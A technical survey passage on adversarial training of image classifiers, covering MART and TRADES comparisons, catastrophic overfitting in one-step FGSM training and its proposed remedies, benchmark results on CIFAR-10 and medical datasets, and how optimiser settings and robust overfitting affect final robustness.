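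Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robustness, while doing the same to the correctly classified ones reduced it only slightly. For the misclassified images, the training loss mattered more than how well the attack was optimised. Attacking them with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference, but adding a KL term to their training loss improved robustness considerably.

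Their method, MART, attacks every image with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy and minimises

BCE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the original image. The factor 1 − p_y(x) avoids a hard division into right and wrong. With λ = 5, the KL term has a weight of 0.5 if p_y(x) is 0.9, and a weight of 4 if it is 0.2. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds −ln(1 − q) to the usual cross-entropy, where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. Unlike TRADES, MART therefore also trains the perturbed image towards its correct label.

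On a wide residual network, the best MART checkpoint had 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.40% for TRADES and 52.68% for PGD training. Wang, Zou and colleagues used a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking and found no sign of it.

### Later comparisons

Early results for new objectives overstated how much the objectives themselves had achieved. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD for TRADES and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) then found that PGD training with early stopping could match TRADES. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reported that the TRADES code also stopped early, and that the two projects differed in other settings, including the penalty on large weights, the attack's starting point and how batch normalisation worked during the attack.

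*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports a more controlled test on CIFAR-10. Every run used the same architecture and training settings, with checkpoints chosen by early stopping and tested with a strong mixture of attacks. In the table, "PGD training" means training that minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images, whatever loss the attack maximises.

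| Trainer's objective | Attack's loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| PGD training | Margin | 85.12% | 48.79% |
| PGD training | KL | 88.21% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% |
| MART | Cross-entropy | 80.51% | 51.93% |

TRADES and MART each gained about 1.1 points over PGD training. These gains are small but probably real, since ten runs of PGD training had a standard deviation of only 0.23. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights and does not change the objective, gained 1.4 points. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 gained 1.0 point. Adding half a million images improved PGD training by 7.6 points, far more than any change of objective, and with those images MART did no better than PGD training.

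Using a margin loss for the attack while training the network on cross-entropy, the pairing that Robey and colleagues later proposed, lowered robust accuracy by two points. Under a weaker attack, it looked better than PGD training, which suggests gradient masking. The result shows that an objective closer to classification error can give a less robust network, but it doesn't refute BETA, because Gowal and colleagues ran one search per image rather than one for each wrong class. They also found moderate masking with MART. In an extreme case, accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

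TRADES can have the same problem, depending on how the developer optimises it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seed. One had 24.41% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.72% under PGD-10 but only 10.42% under AutoAttack.

They then repeated each setting ten times and counted the runs in which PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all ten runs with minibatches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. With minibatches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also removed the problem. With β = 1 it happened in every run they tried, and with β = 6 it rarely happened. So the same objective can produce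 a robust network or one with masked gradients, depending on the SGD settings.

A large benchmark of pretrained networks gives TRADES more support. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training in 1,440 configurations, covering 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets, and tuned the settings separately for each. Both objectives used the same cross-entropy attack, so the comparison isolates the trainer's loss. TRADES did better overall, especially in large networks, but the two were about equal in attention-based networks. For one small network, TRADES raised average accuracy over all the tests from about 43% to 49%. Training length mattered more. When all the weights were trained, the best total accuracy after 50 epochs was 61% higher than the best after five.

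A new objective may help partly because it is easier to optimise. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that two ingredients of TRADES make the adversarial loss smoother. Using the model's own probabilities as the target instead of a hard label limits how fast the loss can change, and mixing clean and adversarial losses limits how fast the gradient can change. Training can safely take larger steps on a smoother loss, so a gain from TRADES does not by itself show that cross-entropy was the wrong loss to maximise.

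Researchers still use TRADES and MART as reference points. *TASER* (2026), for example, compares its method with TRADES at β = 6 and MART at λ = 5, close to the original settings. For one-step training, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) argues that changes to the attack or the loss have not eliminated the sudden collapse of robustness, because the training objective is nearly flat in the direction of the collapsed solution.

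## Why does training against a one-step attack suddenly lose its robustness?

Training against FGSM takes less computation than most other forms of adversarial training. Each weight update takes two gradient computations, compared with eight for training with seven-step PGD. It works at first, but then, often within a single epoch, the network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still classifying FGSM examples correctly. *Fast is better than free* named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020, and it also affects many one-step methods designed since.

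### A collapse that the training log hides

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, where they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The training loop computes only FGSM examples, so the network appears in the log to have suddenly become much better. A developer has to run a multi-step attack to find the problem, and a weak one may miss it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan tested a network during its collapse with PGD limited to three steps of 2/255. Robust accuracy under this attack appeared to rise to 86%, even though ten-step PGD fooled the network on nearly every image. The collapsed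 network has masked gradients, and training with the same one-step attack rarely repairs it.

### When a single step is enough

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier because the input gradient points the same way everywhere in the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

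Here η is random noise within the budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the gradients are nearly at right angles. In their experiment, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions.

A simple example shows how curvature can make a single step useless. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step that the attacker takes, and suppose that the loss on a two-class problem is

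L(t) = 0.6 + 2t − 2.5t²

| Fraction of the step | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | 0.6 | Correct |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | Wrong |
| 1 (FGSM example) | 0.1 | Correct |

Extrapolating from the slope at t = 0 gives a loss of 2.6 after the full step, but the step overshoots the peak and lands on an image that is easier to classify than the original. Training on that image does not correct the error at t = 0.4, which PGD would find with smaller steps.

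*SORA* reports the same pattern in a real network that collapsed after training at 8/255. The network's accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and argues that a fixed step size encourages it. If every attack uses the same step size, the network can lower its training loss by classifying correctly at that distance from the image, even if it fails at smaller distances.

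FGSM is accurate at the start of training because the network's gradient alignment is high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and their residual network started at 0.85. Training later moves the weights to a region where the attack is inaccurate. A small budget makes this less likely. On CIFAR-10, the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared were about equally robust up to a budget of 6/255 and differed widely beyond it.

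### A network with four filters

They also produced a collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. With a budget of 10/255, gradient alignment and accuracy under PGD again fell together. One of the filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours.

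A one-dimensional Laplace filter has the weights (−1, 2, −1). Applied to smoothly changing brightness values of 10, 11 and 12, it gives −10 + 22 − 12 = 0. If noise changes the values to 9, 12 and 11, the output becomes 4. The output of a filter that averages the three pixels would change by only a third, so the Laplace filter is far more sensitive to noise.

This sensitivity affects the gradient through the ReLU that follows the filter. The gradient passes only through positions where the filter's output is positive. On an original image most outputs of the learned filter were negative, but a little random noise made nearly half of them positive. For a single filter whose positions all count equally, gradient alignment is

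b / √(nm)

where n positions are active on the original image, m on the noisy one and b on both. With n = 4, m = 49 and b = 2, it is 2/14, or about 0.14.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace-like filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. So catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network or many weights. In deep networks, however, they could not find individual filters responsible for it.

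### Following the weights through a collapse

To study how a deep network's weights move during training, Pan trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while clean accuracy rose. Across three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Checkpoints taken every 25 batches showed that the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

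Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which the training code updated after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

The table compares two checkpoints of the current weights w, taken 100 batches apart.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

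Over the same period, the averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46%. The cosine gave some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Images classified by the smallest margin tended to lose robustness first, and the order was similar in a second training run.

To see how the training loss changes between the averaged and the collapsed weights, Pan measured it along the straight line

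w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1

and computed a new one-step attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line and was no lower at the collapsed end. Over the same distance, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its accuracy under PGD-10.

This would explain why SGD does not undo the collapse. In one update, the expected movement along a direction v is −η ∇L·v, which is close to zero if the loss is flat in that direction. Random variation between minibatches can then move the weights along v, and the average gradient does little to move them back.

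But the path may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss makes it seem. Pan's protocol used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100% to about 64%, so even a network that hits this target exactly has a loss of about 1.44. If the actual loss was around 1.9, it could fall by at most 0.46, and a 7.5% change would be 0.14, nearly a third of that. A flat path is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in which accuracy on FGSM examples doubled during the collapse. In their network, training against FGSM seems to have favoured the collapsed weights.

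The averaged weights survived the event itself because, after 75 batches, the new weights make up only 4% of the average. This delay probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Pan examined 11 published CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and never collapsed in the other seven, even though the later weights make up about two thirds of the average within six epochs of a collapse.

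### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan replaces the current weights with the average, w̄, when robustness starts to fall. After every epoch, the developer measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than eight percentage points below its best value, training continues from w̄. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. The timing of the reset matters. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

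Pan combined the resets with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 50.45% ± 0.20 accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs of about an hour each. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% in about two hours.

Four runs are too few to establish that the resets prevent collapse. Pan calculates that seeing no collapse in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Without resets, two of the four random seeds collapsed. With them, all four stayed robust, but only one of the two that had collapsed triggered a reset, so the resets can't be why the other stayed robust. Pan notes elsewhere that adding measurements to a run alters its random numbers and so changes which seeds collapse, which may be what happened here. That seed's original collapse would also have gone undetected,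 because accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59% while accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set fell to 26%.

The remedy also fails on plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan had traced the drift. Resets gave a final accuracy of 38.34%, about the same as choosing the best checkpoint without them. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which shifts the average too. Random variation on a flat loss would not produce such a bias, so the loss probably slopes slightly but steadily towards the collapsed weights.

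Pan's theory consists of three informal propositions, and the one about averaging has a gap. It assumes that the weights' squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps T, as in a random walk, while the squared distance of their average shrinks as 1/T. But in an ordinary random walk, the average's squared distance also grows in proportion to T, at about a third of the rate, so averaging slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

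### Shortcuts in the data

If something does push the weights towards collapse, it may come from the images. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested this by adding an artificial pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

x̃ = x + β v(y)

The pattern v(y) differs for each class y and has entries of +1 and −1, so β sets its strength. An attacker with a budget of ε can reverse the pattern at every pixel if ε is larger than β. If β is 8/255 and ε is 6/255, the attacker can reduce the pattern to a quarter of its strength, and the rest of the image then easily masks it.

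Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at budgets (ε) of 4/255 and 6/255, which cause no collapse on the original images. Adding a weak pattern to the images made no difference, and adding a very strong one gave high robustness because the network could rely on it even under attack. Robust accuracy fell to zero when the pattern's strength, β, was close to ε. They found the same effect on other datasets, in a wider network and with a budget measured in Euclidean distance.

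They also tested which information the networks used by removing the patterns from the test images or adding patterns from the wrong class. Until the collapse, a network trained with FGSM used both the pattern and the original image. Afterwards it used only the pattern, like a network with standard training. A network trained with PGD kept using both. They conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut that lets the network reach high accuracy from easy features without learning robust ones. An accurate attack would penalise this reliance on the pattern, but FGSM stops doing so once the loss becomes strongly curved.

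This is the best evidence that the data can cause a collapse, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed the data and left the training method alone. Their result doesn't show that ordinary photographs contain features that act the same way. Testing that directly is difficult because robust and non-robust features are hard to tell apart in real images.

### Labels hidden in the perturbation

The attack could also give the network a shortcut, because an FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label and can reveal it. For the linear classifier in the first section, the perturbation is −yε · sign(wᵢ), so anyone who knows the weights can work out y. In 2023, He and colleagues proposed a "self-fitting" account along these lines. In this account, the network learns to extract information from the perturbation through a pathway separate from the one that processes the image, according to *Unveiling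 the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Zhao and colleagues compare this with a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some of the training images. The network then learns to give a particular answer whenever the trigger is present. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and a collapsed network recognises the trigger instead of resisting the attack.

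To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from it. The term prevented collapse in all eight combinations of two one-step methods, two networks and two datasets, with perturbations of up to 16/255. They also tried a standard method for removing backdoors, which is to train for one epoch on unperturbed images. This restored the network, but the collapse tended to return when one-step training resumed.

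Their more lasting remedy penalises unusually large weights, because collapsed networks contain a few of them. If r is a weight's distance from its layer's mean divided by the size of that mean, the penalty on the weight is multiplied by exp(r − 10). This factor is about 0.007 for r = 5 and 7.4 for r = 12, so ordinary weights go almost unpenalised. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, all three runs stayed stable and ended at 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% without the penalty. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse.

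In the four-filter network, one filter's weights also grew far larger than the others'. But Pan found that the change in a deep network was spread more widely across the weights. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4% to only 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse.

One of the measurements by Zhao and colleagues also fits their account poorly. The perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped completely afterwards, which is the opposite of what one would expect if each class had acquired its own trigger. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers are only a small component of the perturbations. They did prevent the collapse, but this doesn't confirm their account, because random noise can also prevent it without targeting triggers.

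The accounts are largely compatible, since all of them describe a network whose loss has become so curved that FGSM no longer finds its errors. They disagree about whether random drift, easy features in the images or label information in the attack brings the weights to that state. The experiment with added patterns clearly shows that the data helps cause the failure in at least some cases. The evidence for pure drift is weakest for plain FGSM training.

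### Random starts and stronger noise

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM at a random point within the budget, take a step of size α (usually 1.25ε), and clip the result. *Fast is better than free* suggested that this helps by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion refuted this by training with PGD perturbations that they had pushed to the limit of the budget at every pixel. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made no difference. They proposed instead that a random start works by making the average perturbation smaller. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

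√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reports that, on CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest budget that FGSM training could handle from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. The random start also reduces the average perturbation size, to about 7/255 when ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255. When each run was stopped before its collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

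Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) prevented collapse with a method called N-FGSM, which used larger perturbations than plain FGSM.

1. Add random noise between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take a full FGSM step of size ε.
3. Train on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

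With ε = 8/255, the root-mean-square change is about 12/255, and a single pixel can change by up to 24/255. Leaving out the clipping matters because clipping can cancel most of the attack. If the noise raises a pixel by 6/255 and the attack adds 8/255, clipping the total change to 8/255 leaves only 2/255 from the attack. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping greatly reduced robustness, and that the reduction was larger with more noise.

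They also plotted the loss around images at the end of training. It was distorted after training with plain or random-start FGSM, but not after N-FGSM. Strong noise therefore seems to work by keeping the loss smooth over a wide region, which keeps the single step accurate. Adding the noise takes almost no extra computation.

### Penalising curvature

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

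λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the original and the noisy image point the same way, and λ sets its strength. Because the penalty depends on gradients, SGD must differentiate through them, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. In CIFAR-10 experiments, GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 and in runs as long as 200 epochs.

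Others have had less success with GradAlign. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, all three GradAlign runs collapsed. *SORA* reports that GradAlign reached only 0.77% accuracy under AutoAttack on a set of medical images. A likely reason is that a λ suited to one dataset, budget and training schedule may be too weak for another. ELLE, a later method, also encourages the loss to be linear near each image, with mixed results.

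### Bilevel methods and LIET

Bilevel methods treat the attack as a separate optimisation problem whose solution the weight update depends on. FGSM-PCO uses this formulation to prevent catastrophic overfitting and gives high clean accuracy, but its robustness depends strongly on the dataset. LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training. This should help if a network collapses by extracting labels from perturbations, so LIET's good results give some support to the self-fitting and backdoor accounts.

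### Adapting the step size

SORA varies the size of the attack step according to how curved the loss is. It uses two input gradients, g at the randomly chosen starting point and g′ at the perturbed image. The training loop already computes g for the attack, and it can obtain g′ with almost no extra computation while computing the weight gradient. A drop in the cosine between g and g′, which the paper calls PertAlign, is an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

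To set the step size, SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio

sign(g)·g′ / Σ|gᵢ|

If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and the ratio is 1. If the slope has disappeared by the end of the step, the ratio is 0, and if the attack has passed a peak it is negative. The largest step for the next minibatch is

α\* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) )

on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255 and v = 0.9, the formula gives the maximum of 16/255. At v = 0.5 the step is about 10/255, and at v = 0 about 5/255. Each pixel then receives a random step between zero and α\*, so the network cannot adapt to a single distance.

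The formula approximates the loss by a quadratic function, whose peak can be calculated from two gradients. SORA applies the result to the next minibatch, which contains different images, so it relies on curvature being similar across the dataset. That assumption is reasonable for catastrophic overfitting, which usually affects almost all images at once. The step stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run on CIFAR-10 but changed continually on the medical images, where removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

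### Comparing the methods

Pan and Yao (2026), who had also helped to develop LIET, compared more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with three random seeds per method and no extra data. The table gives some of their results at a budget of 8/255, with the standard deviation over the seeds. Two of the strongest one-step methods are FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information about earlier gradients, and NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions near each image.

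| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.52% ± 0.32 | 50 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
| Free training | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 |
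| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

N-FGSM was about as robust as GradAlign and took a third of the time. LIET and NuAT came within half a point of the best PGD result in less than half the time.

The spread for ELLE is so large that the average doesn't represent a typical run. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give this mean and standard deviation. A developer who trains once could get a robust network or one with almost no robustness. Under PGD-10, ELLE averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46, so most of the failure didn't show up under this weaker attack.

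A method can also have a small spread and still be unstable. Plain FGSM training has a standard deviation of only 0.30 in the table, yet it collapsed around epoch 20 in all three of Pan's runs under the same protocol. The table doesn't show this collapse because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. This selects a network from before the collapse, and weight averaging can delay the collapse further. Zhao and colleagues report results for both the best checkpoint and the end of training. At a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM had 12.63% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at the end.

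The conclusion also depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD with weight averaging separately, and it is 6.2 points more robust than plain PGD. Plain PGD also used slightly less memory than averaged PGD, while plain FGSM used the same amount as averaged PGD. The plain PGD runs therefore almost certainly lacked the averaging that the one-step methods had. Averaged PGD is the fairer comparison, and N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind it, although it beats plain PGD by 3.4 points. No one-step method in the benchmark beat averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, LIET was level with averaged PGD, at 19.88% against 19.77%, and took 3.2 hours instead of 7.9.

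### Harder datasets

Good results on CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to other datasets. NuAT was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 was only 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET. FGSM-PCO's accuracy fell to 11.24% on Tiny ImageNet.

The differences are even larger on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images of tissue. The benchmark by Pan and Yao doesn't include SORA, but the SORA paper compares the method with others on PathMNIST, using an 18-layer residual network and a budget of 8/255.

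| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.62% | 50.70% |

SORA used the same settings on every dataset. Its developers report that they searched for settings that would make the other methods work well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, but found none. But SORA's lead over ELLE is within the variation between runs, and two-step PGD was more robust than any of the one-step methods. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM scored slightly higher than SORA, at 48.15% against 47.06%.

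The architecture also affects whether training collapses. Plain FGSM training of a small vision transformer, an attention-based image classifier, did not collapse on CIFAR-10. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.91%, close to the 22.21% for two-step PGD. But when training on PathMNIST started from the same architecture, FGSM reached only 8.02%, compared with 25.74% for SORA and 43.09% for two-step PGD.

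## Why do the outer optimiser's settings change the final robustness?

Multi-step training usually avoids the sudden collapse of one-step training, but the result still depends on how the developer updates the weights. The learning-rate schedule, the penalty on large weights and the choice of checkpoint can each change robust accuracy by several percentage points, more than most changes to the objective do. SGD has more difficulty here than in standard training because the gradient of the worst-case loss can change abruptly, and because a network can keep getting more robust on its training images while getting less robust on new ones.

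### Gradients that jump

The worst-case loss φ has a kink wherever two perturbations with different weight gradients tie for the highest loss. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, work out how large the resulting jumps can be. For any two settings of the weights,

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θδ

As before, L_θθ and L_θδ limit how fast the weight gradient changes when the weights or the perturbation move, respectively. The L_θθ term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the L_θδ term remains because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one side of the budget to the other, a distance of 2ε.

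Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, an input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). If the attacker can change x by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

At θ = 0, the slope of the loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right. With ε = 0.6, the slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8, so gradient descent lowers θ from either side, as it would without an attacker. With ε = 1.2, the slope goes from −0.1 to 1.1, so gradient descent pushes θ towards zero from both sides. At zero, the model gives the same output for every input. For linear classifiers with three or more classes, Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget always makes zero weights optimal.

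They also show that the jumps weaken the usual guarantee for SGD, which is that the gradient eventually becomes small on a smooth loss. For the worst-case loss, they can prove only that, late in a long run, the gradient norm exceeds 4εL_θδ with probability below one third.

Their measurements on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation. Over the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their random starting point more slowly. Over the last 2,000, larger budgets gave larger gradients. Standard training ended with gradients close to zero, but the weights were still changing when adversarial training ended.

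An experiment tested whether switching attacks cause the trouble. It shifted the trained weights slightly both ways along a chosen direction and compared the PGD perturbations for the same images. When the direction was random, the perturbations were nearly the same. When it was the direction where the loss curved most, they were much less alike, and the robust error rose sharply.

Their remedy is to raise the budget gradually from zero at the start of training. On MNIST, this made training work over a wider range of learning rates, whereas gradually raising the learning rate did not have the same benefit. The gain on CIFAR-10 was small. For the 18-layer network, accuracy under the step-adjusting version of PGD rose from 42.7% to 44.3%. Resetting the learning rate twice and combining the three networks saved during training gave 49.7% even with a constant budget, and the gradual budget added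 only 0.6 points to that. The single networks came from the end of 200 epochs, when robustness is usually past its peak, so the comparison overstates the benefit of combining networks.

### Longer and more variable gradients

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) measured the weight gradients of individual CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over all training epochs. Gradient variance here is the average squared distance between one image's gradient and the mean gradient.

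| Budget ε in training | Average gradient length | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 4.25 | 118.1 |
| 2/255 | 5.10 | 118.7 |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 121.8 |
| 6/255 | 7.73 | 141.7 |
| 8/255 | 10.04 | 185.2 |
| 10/255 | 14.21 | 253.5 |

At 8/255, the standard deviation of the gradient, the square root of its variance, is a quarter higher than in standard training. The variance of a minibatch's average gradient is the variance for one image divided by the number of images, so a minibatch needs about 200 images to have as little gradient noise as 128 images in standard training. The length of the average gradient increases more, to 2.4 times its length in standard training. Longer gradients act like a higher learning rate, so a rate that suits standard training may be too high for adversarial training.

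When Dabouei and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75, gradient length and variance fell in standard training, as one would expect near a minimum, but rose in adversarial training.

They proposed an optimiser, ENGM (example-normalised gradient descent with momentum), that limits how much any one image can contribute. It multiplies the gradient gᵢ of image i by

wᵢ = min(α/‖gᵢ‖, 1)

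so that no gradient is longer than α. Suppose three images have gradients of length 2, 4 and 20 in the same direction. The third supplies 77% of their sum. With α = 5, its gradient shrinks to 5 and its share to 45%.

ENGM needs a separate backward pass for every image, which raised the time per iteration from 0.60 to 5.06 seconds. A faster version uses the length of the input gradient in place of the length of the weight gradient, because Dabouei and colleagues found that the two are closely correlated. One extra backward pass gives the input gradients for the whole minibatch, so an iteration takes 0.75 seconds.

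The next table compares the methods on an 18-layer network, with results averaged over three runs. Its last column shows the drop in PGD-20 accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one, as a share of the best accuracy.

| Weight update | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Late fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 84.70% | 46.77% | 13.2% |
| Limit on the minibatch gradient | 83.98% | 47.59% | 10.1% |
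| Same length for every image's gradient | 82.91% | 46.54% | 12.0% |
| ENGM, cheaper version | 84.36% | 48.06% | 6.5% |
| ENGM | 83.44% | 49.24% | 3.9% |

ENGM's drop in accuracy late in training is uncertain, because the accuracy Dabouei and colleagues report for its last checkpoint implies a drop of only 0.5%. Its 2.5-point advantage under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint does not depend on the last checkpoint's accuracy.

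They attribute the gain to lower variance and prove a convergence bound for ENGM that depends on α instead of the variance. Their own comparison casts some doubt on this explanation, because giving every image's gradient the same length also bounds the variance but made the network slightly less robust than ordinary SGD did. ENGM may help by changing what the network learns. Shrinking only the long gradients reduces the influence of the images that the network finds hardest, so the updates no longer follow the gradient of the average loss.

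### The fall after the learning rate drops

Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on PGD-perturbed test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robustness on the training images had kept rising.

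The same thing happened on other datasets and with budgets measured in Euclidean distance.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 per pixel | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 128/255 Euclidean | 71.6% | 68.9% |
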